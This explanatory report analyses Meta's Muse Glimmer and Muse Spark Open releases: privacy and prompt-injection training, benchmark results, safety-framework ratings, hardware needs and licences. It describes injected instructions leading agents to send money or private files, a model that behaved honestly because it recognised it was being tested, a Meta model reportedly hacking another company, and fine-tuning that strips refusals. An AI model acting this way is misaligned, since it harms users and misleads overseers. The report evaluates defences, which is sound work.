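Marta's sister may need to know about the clinic appointment, and so may her employer if she wants Friday off, but the piano buyer doesn't, so a list of secrets wouldn't solve her problem. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed this idea into a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. In this theory, whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on its setting: who sends the information, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which they share it. For example, a doctor may send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist for treatment, but not to a drug company for marketing.

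According to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta trained Muse Glimmer to follow this principle. Muse Spark, the teacher model, wrote example messages under detailed privacy instructions. Meta discarded the examples that included unnecessary information, left out something necessary or failed at the task. It then deleted the instructions from the remaining examples and trained Muse Glimmer on them.

Muse Glimmer was therefore trained on careful replies without any instruction to be careful, and learned to write that way by default. Researchers call this prompt distillation. It means Marta doesn't have to write privacy rules herself or use up space in the model's context on them.

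In reinforcement learning, Meta then penalised the model for oversharing and rewarded it for sharing what was necessary. Without the reward, the safest reply to the piano buyer would be not to offer him a time at all.

### Training against prompt injection

Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives its user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of tokens. Labels can mark where the email begins and ends, but the model still has to learn to treat the text between them as information rather than instructions.

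In some of Meta's training data, a security notice precedes the results of outside tools, and markers identify them as untrusted. An agent program that doesn't add similar labels may get less protection from the training, but Meta doesn't report testing this.

Muse Spark again supplied the examples, this time with hostile instructions planted in the material the agent reads. Meta discarded examples in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions, refused a legitimate request or didn't finish the user's task. The examples also taught Muse Glimmer whose instructions take priority when they conflict. During reinforcement learning, the model lost points whenever it followed a planted instruction. It gained points for completing the task and for noting in its reasoning that the text was untrusted.

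### How often it still goes wrong

Meta compared Muse Glimmer with Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B on two tests. All figures are percentages.

| Test | What it measures | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIMemories, violations | Inappropriate details revealed (lower is better) | 26.4 | 12.1 | 53.4 |
| CIMemories, coverage | Necessary details shared (higher is better) | 64.8 | 53.0 | 66.9 |
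| Siren AgentDojo, attack success | Planted tasks carried out (lower is better) | 28.4 | 25.6 | 40.3 |
| Siren AgentDojo, utility | User's tasks completed despite the attack (higher is better) | 94.2 | 90.8 | 92.7 |

CIMemories uses invented people, each with more than 100 personal details about matters such as health, money and relationships. The tested model handles tasks for them, such as communicating with a doctor, in 2,500 scenarios. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judges which details the tested model shared. Muse Glimmer's 26.4% violation rate is based on the number of details, not the number of messages that contained a leak.

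The two CIMemories scores, coverage and violation rate, are easier to interpret together, because a model that shared details at random would have the same rate for both. Muse Glimmer's coverage is 38 points higher than its violation rate, compared with 41 points for Gemma and 13.5 for Qwen. Muse Glimmer and Gemma are therefore about equally good at distinguishing appropriate details from inappropriate ones, but Gemma shares fewer of both. Qwen reveals twice as many inappropriate details as Muse Glimmer but only slightly more of the necessary ones.

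Gemma's caution is better if leaks are bad enough compared with omissions. If a task has as many private details as necessary ones, Gemma does less harm as long as a leaked detail is at least 0.83 times as bad as a missing one. Marta can usually supply a missing detail in another email, but she can't take back a leak, so she should probably prefer Gemma for this job. For a letter to her doctor, she might prefer Muse Glimmer, since Gemma leaves out nearly half of what the recipient needs.

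A third privacy test, PrivacyLens, appears only in the appendix of *Muse Glimmer 30B*. In each of its 493 situations, an assistant has already looked through the user's information and must write a message or post. Of Muse Glimmer's helpful replies, 49.2% revealed at least one sensitive item. This measure is stricter than the one in CIMemories, because a single leak makes a reply fail. Meta gives no scores for Gemma or Qwen, so it is hard to tell whether this rate is unusually high.

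Users who choose low reasoning strength to save time also give up some privacy. The violation rate on CIMemories rises from 26.4% to 33.4%, and the PrivacyLens rate from 49.2% to 59.6%. The PrivacyLens rate is also 59.6% at xhigh, which is odd and may be a copying error.

Siren AgentDojo tests prompt injection. Each of its 949 scenarios combines an ordinary task in banking, travel booking, office work or online shopping with a planted one, such as sending money or private data to the attacker. The attacker is another AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, which rewrites its injection after each failure and gets up to six attempts. It succeeded against Muse Glimmer in about 270 scenarios. Muse Glimmer is clearly more resistant than Qwen, but the difference between Muse Glimmer and Gemma is small enough to be chance. Reasoning for longer hardly helps, as the attack success rate stays between 27.8% and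 29.9% at all four reasoning strengths.

The high utility score is less reassuring than it looks. The two rates add up to 122.6%, so if both cover the same 949 scenarios, the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's in at least 22.6% of them, or about four in five of the successful attacks. In such a case, Marta would see a polite answer to the buyer about Thursday and have little reason to suspect that the agent had sent her bank statement with it.

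Meta ran all these tests itself, and four of the seven people who wrote CIMemories are also core contributors to Muse Glimmer. They may well have trained the model with that test's idea of privacy in mind. But Meta also published results in which Gemma leaks less and resists attacks slightly better than Muse Glimmer. A bigger problem for home users is that Meta gives no separate privacy scores for the compressed versions, which most of them will run.

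### An agent that is always on

These tests use deliberate attacks and situations that invite oversharing, so Marta's everyday email should go wrong much less often. But an agent that works day and night reads a lot of messages, and an attacker only has to succeed once. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With one attack a week, a 1% success rate per attack gives a 41% chance that at least one succeeds within a year, and a 5% rate gives a 93% chance. The result on Siren AgentDojo corresponds to roughly 5% per attempt, if all six attempts are equally likely to work. The calculation is crude, because most real attackers are probably less skilled than Claude Opus 4.6, and a trick that has failed once will often fail again. It's also unclear how many such attacks an ordinary mailbox receives.

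Meta recommends additional safeguards, such as asking a person to confirm actions that can't be undone. If Marta read each email and checked its attachments before approving it, she could catch both the clinic appointment and the bank statement, but she would lose some of the convenience of having an agent. She could also give the agent a separate mailbox that contains only messages about the piano. It would then have nothing else to disclose, however well the stranger wrote his injection.

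### Meta's own agent

Meta has built stronger safeguards into a different product, a personal agent called Muse. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the agent launched on 8 September 2026, at first only for adults in the US. Despite its name, Muse uses Muse Spark, not Muse Glimmer. It runs in Meta's data centres, where each user gets a virtual machine (VM), an isolated computer simulated in software on a larger one.

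According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), Meta designed Muse assuming that the agent may be under attack. The agent can use passwords without seeing them. A separate program, the Sentinel, checks everything the agent tries to send to the internet and asks the user for permission when necessary. Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, still expects mistakes. Meta offers up to $130,000 to anyone who reports a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

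Muse Glimmer's download includes nothing like the Sentinel, so users have to get similar protection from other software. Marta may therefore be safer from the piano thief with Muse than with a hastily configured local agent, but she would have to trust Meta with her mailbox.

Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that Muse doesn't share conversations or the contents of users' VMs with the company's advertising systems. But Meta can train on users' requests to Muse unless they opt out, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's policies forbid it to look inside users' VMs, but David Singleton, one of its vice presidents, told Wired that it technically could, according to SiliconANGLE.

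The isolation between the VMs and the rest of Meta's systems has already had at least one serious flaw, even though Meta promotes Muse as secure. The flaw was a VM escape, in which a program breaks out of its virtual machine into the system around it. It could have given a Muse user access to sensitive internal databases at Meta. Meta rushed to fix it just before the launch (Koebler, 2026, *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*).

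### Has Meta delivered the private mode?

In the August essay, Zuckerberg compared the promised private mode, which would hide users' data even from Meta, to the encryption in WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. WhatsApp's servers can pass on messages without decrypting them, but an agent has to read an email to answer it, so the text has to exist in readable form somewhere in the data centre.

Meta's solution is confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed-off part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner can't look into. Meta already uses this for some AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages (*Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp*, 2025). Incognito Chat, a text-only mode for Meta's chatbot that doesn't save conversations, uses it too, according to Particle.news' *Meta Rolls Out ‘Incognito Chat’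 for Private Meta AI Conversations on WhatsApp*. The mode Zuckerberg promised is different from both because it involves an agent that works through a person's mailbox.

Meta has announced a Confidential VM for Muse, encrypted with a key that only the user holds. WIRED reports that selected security firms will regularly audit its source code. Meta also plans to publish the finished software and a transparency log, so that users can check what they are connecting to. If this works as intended, Meta couldn't run a less private version without leaving evidence. The current Muse sends some data out of the VM when the model has to process it, so it will be worth checking how the new system protects text on its way to Muse Spark.

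At the September launch, Meta said the Confidential VM would arrive "later this year". *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) still described it as "soon-to-be-available" on 25 September. It is unclear whether Meta had released it by early December, when the deadline was still a few weeks away.

### Should people believe Meta this time?

Meta's record gives people good reason to wait for proof before trusting Muse Glimmer with private information. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had deceived users about their control over their personal information. Fried thinks people distrust Meta after years in which it collected nearly all the data it could, and that only a new track record can change that. Some of the new protections also don't apply to people who use Meta AI through Facebook or Instagram, and Meta's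 policies in August let it train on nearly every conversation with that assistant.

Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, has a different objection. Meta also sells devices with cameras and microphones, such as its AI glasses, and Butler told Fried that confidential processing doesn't protect people who don't want to be recorded. In the piano example, it would protect Marta's data from Meta but wouldn't protect the buyer if she filmed his visit.

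The best argument in Meta's favour is that Muse may not depend on advertising. Heavy users can pay $20 or $100 a month, and Zuckerberg expects to earn a small fee on the purchases Muse makes for people. That income would give Meta less reason to read users' email, although the fees would give it a new reason to encourage them to buy things. The planned audits and published software are also better than a promise alone, because outsiders could use them to catch Meta breaking it.

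Zuckerberg argues in the essay that people won't adopt agents they don't trust with sensitive details, but the early response to Muse suggests otherwise. Fried described it as viral about two weeks after its launch, when the private mode was still unavailable and training on users' conversations was on by default.

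## How did Meta judge that the weights were safe to release?

Meta tested whether Muse Glimmer could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and concluded that it would add little to what other models already offered. Meta inferred from the first Muse Spark's ratings that Muse Glimmer posed a low risk of cyberattacks and loss of human control. When it released Muse Spark Open, Meta said the model had met the company's safety thresholds and promised a full report later.

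### Why weights are harder to release safely

A company that runs a model on its own servers can log requests, block suspicious ones and close accounts. If somebody tricks the model into explaining how to make a nerve agent, the company can fix the problem for every user at once. It can't do that with published weights. The compressed version of Muse Glimmer has been downloaded more than 136,000 times in one month, according to its page, and Meta has no way to update or delete those copies.

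Whoever has the weights can also retrain the model. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but retraining it on a fairly small set of examples in which such requests are answered can often undo this. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), Meta released Muse Spark Open with support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A hospital needs these tools to adapt the model to its own work, but they are just as useful for removing refusals.

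Meta filtered dangerous material out of the first Muse Spark's pre-training data, trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and added guardrails on its servers. Server guardrails are not included when somebody downloads a model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which describes OpenAI's own open-weight models, warns developers that they may have to rebuild such protections themselves, which a criminal won't do. Filtering is probably the hardest of the three protections to undo, because a user would have to find the missing material and train the model on it.

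All this makes Zuckerberg's approach to biological risk harder to apply to open models. In Meta's August essay, he writes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble, and that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples appear. Meta could adjust a hosted model within hours, but once it had published a model's weights, it could only change the next release.

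### Meta's scaling framework

Meta's rules for deciding whether a model is safe to release are in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier Frontier AI Framework. Meta announced the new version in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) on 8 April, the day it launched Muse Spark, and said that the same standards applied to open and closed models.

The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and can't regain that ability. For each area, Meta describes catastrophic outcomes, scenarios that could lead to them, and the skills a model would need. In one scenario, a small group with little training learns enough to carry out complex chemical or biological work. In another, a model helps someone break into a company with ordinary defences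 far more cheaply than anyone could without advanced AI.

Meta then gives the model one of three risk levels:

| Risk level | What it means | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model couldn't contribute substantially to any scenario | Release it |
| High | Releasing the model could contribute substantially to a scenario | Release it only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
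| Critical | Merely developing the model further could contribute substantially, or its release would make a scenario possible and no safeguard would prevent this | Continue development only if the risk is acceptable, and release it only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |

In the cyber tests, for example, Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles that have one target and few defences, and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the model's risk as moderate or lower. This test is stricter than it sounds, because a model that solves each puzzle on only 13% of attempts has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

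A model that does better counts as high-risk until Meta has tested it on realistic attacks. It keeps that rating if, for example, it can break into a network of several computers and reach its goal without setting off an alarm.

The risk level describes the model before any safeguards, so Meta can still release a high-risk model if the safeguards are good enough. For open weights, Meta promises to assume that attackers will retrain the model, and to train it in dangerous skills to find out how capable an attacker could make it.

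Refusals matter little under that assumption. On one biological test, Meta's example of an acceptable result is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time, and 40% of the time when users try known tricks, but a retrained copy might never refuse. So in practice, an open model almost has to be moderate-risk before any safeguards are added. In *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a forum post about the framework's first version, a critic similarly took Meta to mean that it wouldn't release the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities. The critic also found the bar for cyber outcomes very high.

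In October, Meta said that it had evaluated Muse Spark Open under the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". This is probably the same framework under a third name, perhaps with revisions, because it also covers the most severe risks and sets thresholds for release, and Meta had already renamed the framework once. But Meta didn't mention the earlier name in the announcement, so it is unclear whether the thresholds stayed the same.

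### Muse Glimmer's ratings

The framework didn't apply to Muse Glimmer, because Meta reserves it for "Frontier AI" and considers Muse Glimmer too far behind Muse Spark to qualify. Meta's safety team assessed the model anyway and rated it moderate or lower in all three areas.

Meta based only the chemical and biological rating on tests of Muse Glimmer itself. The table shows the percentage scores Meta published. A higher score means a model is more capable and so potentially more dangerous. The scores in the last column come from Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, so the test set-up may have differed slightly.

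| Test | Subject | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Virology lab problems | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 | 49.7 |
| MBCT | Molecular biology | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
| HPCT | Human pathogens | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
| WMDP (Bio) | Hazardous biological knowledge | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| WMDP (Chem) | Hazardous chemical knowledge | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 85.6 |
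| ProtocolQA | Errors in lab protocols | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 | 87.3 |

Meta infers that Muse Glimmer is "unlikely to materially enable new threats". Kimi K3, a larger Chinese open-weight model, beats it on all six tests, so people with enough hardware could already get better answers. Someone working offline on a single PC couldn't easily run Kimi K3 but could run Gemma, which beats Muse Glimmer on four of the six. Muse Glimmer leads Gemma on the other two by only 0.6 points (WMDP (Bio)) and 4.4 points (ProtocolQA), so it does seem to add little on these tests.

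But a model can be no more dangerous than other models and still be unsafe. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on VCT questions from their own specialities when the test was introduced in 2025, so every model in the table outscores them. If each developer compares its new model only with existing ones, the danger can also grow steadily even though no single release adds much. For example, ten releases that each score two points higher than the last would raise the score by 20 points.

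The framework instead uses what people could do without general-purpose AI as its baseline. By that standard, Kimi K3's higher scores don't show that Muse Glimmer is safe, because Kimi K3 might itself be too dangerous. Meta also tested Muse Glimmer on the practical obstacles that usually stop real attackers, and again found the risk moderate or lower. These tests are more relevant, but Meta's download page doesn't give the scores.

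The published tests also consist of questions, so they don't measure how well Muse Glimmer uses tools, which is what it does best. Meta's list of dangerous skills includes running biological design software, which a model can't demonstrate by answering questions about lab protocols.

### The inferred ratings

For cyber risk and loss of control, Meta reasons that Muse Glimmer is "broadly weaker" than Muse Spark 1.0, which it had rated moderate risk or lower. This comparison is a sensible way to judge capabilities, since a model that is worse at hacking will usually do less damage. But Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* assessed a model deployed within Meta AI, a service the company controls, and the framework calls for extra testing, including retraining, before an open release.

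The difference could matter for mass fraud, one of the cyber outcomes in the framework, because scammers need scale more than they need a highly capable model. They could run Muse Glimmer continuously on their own machines, where no provider would notice the pattern and close their accounts. They could do the same with Gemma or Qwen, so the added risk may be small, but Meta estimated that risk instead of measuring it.

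OpenAI tested its largest gpt-oss model more directly, by retraining a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. It concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. Meta's download page for Muse Glimmer reports no such test.

The inference is weaker for loss of control, because a less capable model isn't necessarily better behaved. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a version of Muse Spark shortly before launch and found that it recognised tests as tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. It sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. Muse Spark's good results may therefore overstate how well it behaves, and Muse Glimmer learned from Muse Spark. Still, Muse Glimmer fails more than three quarters of its tasks in a simulated bank, so it is unlikely to escape human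 control for long.

### Muse Spark Open's release

Meta can't make the same argument as easily for Muse Spark Open. The first Muse Spark outscored Kimi K3 on three of the six chemical and biological tests, and Muse Spark Open is based on a later version. Unless Meta reduced the model's knowledge in these areas, Muse Spark Open may well be among the most capable open models in them.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because of the risks of open weights. The announcement summarises the results as "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and leaves the details to the model card. It doesn't give a risk level. The extra training was a precaution if Meta rated the model's risk as moderate before any safeguards, but if Meta rated it as high, the release depended on safeguards that would still work after retraining, which is much harder to show.

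The full evaluation report was due "soon", but it is unclear whether Meta had published it by early December. It could answer many of these questions. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which covers a closed model, explains how the company decided to deploy that model, how it tested for each catastrophic risk, and what testers found when they tried to provoke harmful behaviour.

Version 2 of the framework commits Meta to updating its report promptly when a closed model becomes an open one, but it doesn't clearly require Meta to do so before releasing the weights. If an outside biologist finds a mistake in the report on Muse Spark Open, Meta won't be able to restrict the model as it could a hosted one, because people will already have the weights.

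Meta's announcement doesn't cite an outside safety test. Outsiders can now run their own tests without Meta's permission, which is an advantage of open weights.

Meta had recently launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, without releasing its weights. Wang gave security and performance as the reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*), so safety was at most part of the decision.

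### The summer break-in

Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that a Meta model hacked another company days before Zuckerberg published his essay. They don't identify the model or the company it hacked. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told them that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable, and called for governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development.

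If the model was a version of Muse Spark, the incident casts some doubt on the cyber rating that Muse Glimmer inherited. But a break-in can be serious and still fall far short of Meta's threshold, which concerns large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Aguirre mainly objects to building superintelligence at all, an objection that applies equally to closed and open models.

Open weights make such incidents harder to deal with. Meta can stop an agent on its own servers that breaks into another company, and it can study the logs. If a copy of Muse Glimmer on someone's home computer does the same, only the person running it can easily stop it, and that person may be the attacker. Wide access to AI wouldn't help the victim find the computer responsible, even if it also strengthens defenders, as Zuckerberg argues.

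### Who decides on a release?

Under version 2 of Meta's framework, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves each release. Wang, the Chief AI Officer, supervises the director and also runs the lab that builds the models, so he has an interest in releasing them. The board of directors only oversees the company's overall compliance.

In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg promised the board a new role that goes further, writing that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker". The board would approve the safety criteria, which is a real power, and review each release against them. But it may not have the power to stop a release, and Zuckerberg doesn't specify whether the review would come before the release, when it would be most useful.

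It is unclear whether the board reviewed either model. Muse Glimmer came out on the same day as the essay, when Meta was still setting up the new structure. The announcement of Muse Spark Open doesn't mention the board.

The directors' independence also has limits. An independent director usually doesn't work for the company or have close financial ties to it, but Zuckerberg can replace directors who disagree with him. He acknowledges that Meta is "founder-controlled", and he has most of the shareholder votes because many of his shares carry ten votes each. Someone who owns 14% of a company in such shares has 62% of the votes if everyone else's shares carry one.

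The directors will probably also rely on Wang's staff for the test results. But the directors have legal duties to the company, and one who resigned over an unsafe release would badly embarrass Meta, so the change provides some check. A body with its own testers, whose members Zuckerberg couldn't remove, would be a much stronger one. He writes that an industry-wide version of the process would be helpful, but doesn't say who should run it.

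## Did Meta keep its promise on Muse Spark 1.2?

Meta largely kept its promise. On 15 October 2026, anyone who accepted its terms could download a version of Muse Spark 1.2. The release came later than most people would have expected in August, and the weights are not exactly the ones Meta was using that month. Muse Spark was also no longer Meta's best model.

| | What Meta said in August | What it did in October | Kept? |
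|---|---|---|---|
| Model | "The weights for Muse Spark 1.2" (Zuckerberg); an open-weight version of it (Wang) | Released a version with extra safety training | Yes by Wang's wording, not quite by Zuckerberg's |
| Timing | "Soon"; news reports said "in coming weeks" | Released it after 66 days | Yes, but slowly |
| Licence | Nothing | Used its own licence, which limits commercial use | Meta had promised nothing |

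### The 66 days

Meta gave no reason for the wait when it announced the release. The anonymous news site 0dev reported that Meta was still teasing the release around the start of September, so the company doesn't seem to have ever dropped the plan.

Meta gave the model more safety training and adapted it to chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, which must have taken time. Apple may also have influenced the release date. On the same day as the weights came out, it released a new version of MLX, its software for running models on Macs, and published its own speed tests of the model in *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026).

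Meta may also have wanted a better closed model on the market first. It launched Muse Wonder on 12 October, three days before it opened Muse Spark. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) mentions a second closed model, Wonder Full. Wang said that Meta generally doesn't open its most capable models, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026). Opening Muse Spark 1.2 in August would have gone against that policy, because it was then the most advanced model Meta had launched, but by 15 October it no longer was. This evidence is circumstantial, and the safety training alone could explain the two-month delay.

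### What Meta released

Muse Spark Open is a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters. It has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token, according to NVIDIA (2026). Including the parts that every token uses, 42 billion parameters are active per token. Its context window is one million tokens, about eight times as long as Muse Glimmer's.

The model takes in sound and video as well as text and images. Meta calls it only "natively multimodal", but PyTorch and NVIDIA both list audio and video. Each second of sound becomes 12.5 tokens, according to *What Muse Spark Open's 816B size means for developers* (Owen, 2026), a summary of Hugging Face's launch post. An hour-long meeting would take up 45,000 tokens, less than 5% of the context.

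Meta published the weights at full precision and in NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia. People can download them from Hugging Face or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The vendor Mixpeek notes that the Hugging Face download is gated, meaning users must request access or accept conditions first. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* offers compressed copies for llama.cpp. As with Muse Glimmer, users can choose among four reasoning strengths but can't switch the reasoning off.

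Developers can also train the model further with TorchTitan, a free program from the PyTorch project. But retraining all the weights needs about 13 terabytes of memory, or more than 90 of Nvidia's H200 data-centre cards, by a common rule of thumb of 16 bytes per parameter. A hospital would almost certainly train a small set of added weights instead, or use Muse Glimmer.

### How it differs from the model Meta serves

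Mixpeek points out that the weights behind Meta's own paid service are still closed. Muse Spark Open is a separate version, and PyTorch explains that its extra safety training is meant to make it harder to misuse when it runs without the guardrails on Meta's servers.

Such training can also affect harmless requests. A security firm that asks for malicious code to test its defences might get more refusals than before, so a company that moves from Meta's service to the open weights should repeat its tests of the model. A researcher who wants to explain something Muse Spark 1.2 did on Meta's service in August can't be sure the open version would do the same. For most other people, the difference from what Zuckerberg literally promised probably doesn't matter much.

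By October Meta also had a newer version, Muse Spark 1.3. According to PyTorch, it shares its base model with Muse Spark Open, so the two differ only in their later training. Pre-training is usually the most expensive stage, and people who download the open model benefit from the same pre-training as users of the newer one.

It is harder to judge how far Muse Spark Open is behind Muse Wonder. Meta says Muse Wonder is more capable but published no benchmark results for it, according to AiSeek. Still, the model Meta released was one people had reason to want. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin".

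### How much memory it needs

All 816 billion parameters have to stay in memory, which takes 816 GB at 8 bits per parameter and 408 GB at exactly 4 bits. A Mac Studio with Apple's M5 Ultra chip can have up to 512 GB, so the 4-bit version appears to fit on one machine.

It doesn't, because the NVFP4 version actually takes up about 493 GB, according to Apple, which leaves too little room for the calculations. The format stores an extra 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, so it really uses 4.5 bits per weight. Meta also seems to have compressed only the experts, which hold about 97% of the parameters:

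- Experts: 792 billion parameters × 4.5 bits ≈ 445 GB
- Everything else: 24 billion parameters × 16 bits ≈ 49 GB

The total of 494 GB is almost exactly what Apple reports.

The key-value cache needs additional memory. Owen cites Hugging Face's estimate of about 250 kilobytes per token, or 266 GB for the full context. That is nearly 20 times as much per token as Muse Glimmer needs. The table shows how many 512 GB Macs each format would need, ignoring working memory.

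| Format | Weights | Weights and full cache | 512 GB Macs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision (16 bits) | 1,632 GB | 1,898 GB | 4 |
| 8 bits | 816 GB | 1,082 GB | 3 |
| NVFP4 | 493 GB | 759 GB | 2 |

Meta's statement that two Mac Studios can hold "an entire model" is therefore true of the 4-bit version but not the full-precision version.

Nobody could buy those two Macs on the day of the release. *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model* (Voorhees, 2026) reported that the 512 GB machine was due at the end of the year and that Apple hadn't announced a price. The 256 GB machine with two terabytes of storage already cost over $11,000. Four of those would also have enough memory for the 4-bit version, but would cost more than $44,000 in total.

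Hugging Face's own examples use data-centre hardware. According to Owen, they run the full-precision model on 32 H200 cards and the 4-bit one on a single server with Nvidia's newer B200 cards. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to use, and this one is too big to run at home.

### How fast it runs on Macs

As with Muse Glimmer, the speed depends mainly on how fast the machine can read the active weights from memory:

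tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

At exactly 4 bits each, 42 billion parameters take up 21 GB. The M5 Ultra reads 1.2 terabytes per second, so it can generate at most about 57 tokens a second.

The real limit is probably less than half of that. If Meta compressed only the experts, the parts that every token uses are still at full precision. The eight of 256 experts used for each token hold about 25 billion of the 42 billion active parameters, or 14 GB. The other 17 billion, at two bytes each, add about 35 GB. The Mac would have to read nearly 49 GB per token, which would limit it to about 25 tokens a second.

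A second Mac doesn't necessarily raise this limit. In the simplest arrangement, called pipeline parallelism, the first Mac computes the first half of the layers and passes the result to the second, which computes the rest. This solves the memory problem, but with a single user each Mac is idle half the time. In tensor parallelism, the Macs split every layer between them and read their shares at the same time. Four Macs could in theory reach about 99 tokens a second this way, but they have to exchange results within every layer, which takes time.

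KMUG's *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026) reports that Apple measured 36.73 tokens a second on four Macs with tensor parallelism and a context of 8,192 tokens. That is a little over a third of the theoretical limit. At this speed, a 10,000-token answer, including reasoning, takes about four and a half minutes.

This figure is easy to misread because Meta advertises two Macs, while Apple's best result is for four. KMUG notes that the model ran much faster on four machines than on two. Doubling the number of machines can hardly more than double the speed, so two Macs with tensor parallelism should generate at least 18 tokens a second.

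A test of a different model suggests these estimates are about right. MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* reports up to 17 tokens a second for GLM-5.2, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters, on a single Mac with the older M3 Ultra chip. The M5 Ultra has nearly 1.5 times the memory bandwidth, so it might reach 25 tokens a second. The comparison is rough because the two models may differ in active parameters and compression.

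Meta also tried the model on practical tasks on Macs. The model fixed bugs and added features in Ice Cubes, an app for the social network Mastodon, and edited footage in the video program DaVinci Resolve. Meta doesn't say how long these tasks took or how often the model failed.

### Hosting, cost and use

Most users of Muse Spark Open will probably run it through a hosting company. Meta listed seven on the first day: Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius, OpenRouter and Together AI. Muse Glimmer, which is far easier to run at home, had only two hosting services in late November. A hosted model can also be much faster. NVIDIA advertises up to 600 tokens a second for one user on its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 data-centre processors, though this is a maximum claimed by the company that sells the rack. At that speed, the 10,000-token answer would take about 17 seconds.

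It is unclear how many people use the model. Download counts would be a poor guide, because one hosting company can download the weights once and serve thousands of customers.

Running the model on Macs is unlikely to save money. Four Macs running day and night at the speed Apple measured would generate about 3.2 million tokens a day, worth roughly $13.50 at Meta's July price of $4.25 per million. At that rate, recouping $44,000 would take nearly nine years, even with free electricity. This somewhat understates the Macs' value, because Meta also charged for input and the machines can handle several requests at once. Still, a law firm's better reason to buy them is to keep its clients' contracts in the building.

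## What do the licences allow?

Anyone may use, change and sell Muse Glimmer with almost no conditions. Muse Spark Open is free for most developers, but Meta requires a label on products that contain it, forbids some uses, and wants a separate agreement with larger companies that sell access to it. Its terms are closer to those of Meta's old Llama models than to Muse Glimmer's.

### The Llama licences

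Meta wrote its own licences for Llama and changed them from one generation to the next. The best-known condition concerns very large companies. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires a company to get individual permission from Meta, which can refuse for any reason, if the company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the release. In practice this affects almost no one but a handful of Meta's biggest rivals. Llama 3.2 came out on 25 September 2024, so only the number of users in August 2024 matters, and a company that passed 700 million a year later could keep using the model.

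Everyone else may use, modify and redistribute the model for free, and owns their modifications. But a company that offers a product containing Llama must display "Built with Llama", supply a copy of the licence and follow Meta's use policy. If it releases a model it made from Llama or trained on Llama's outputs, the model's name must begin with "Llama".

The rule on outputs used to be much stricter. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited using the outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta replaced this ban with the naming rule when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Even the naming rule was hard to enforce. DeepSeek called one of its Llama-based models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, although the rule required the name to begin with "Llama".

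Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans obvious abuses such as fraud and terrorism, but some of its other bans could affect legitimate businesses. It rules out military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery, so a forklift manufacturer couldn't let Llama 4 steer its trucks. It also forbids removing the model's safety measures.

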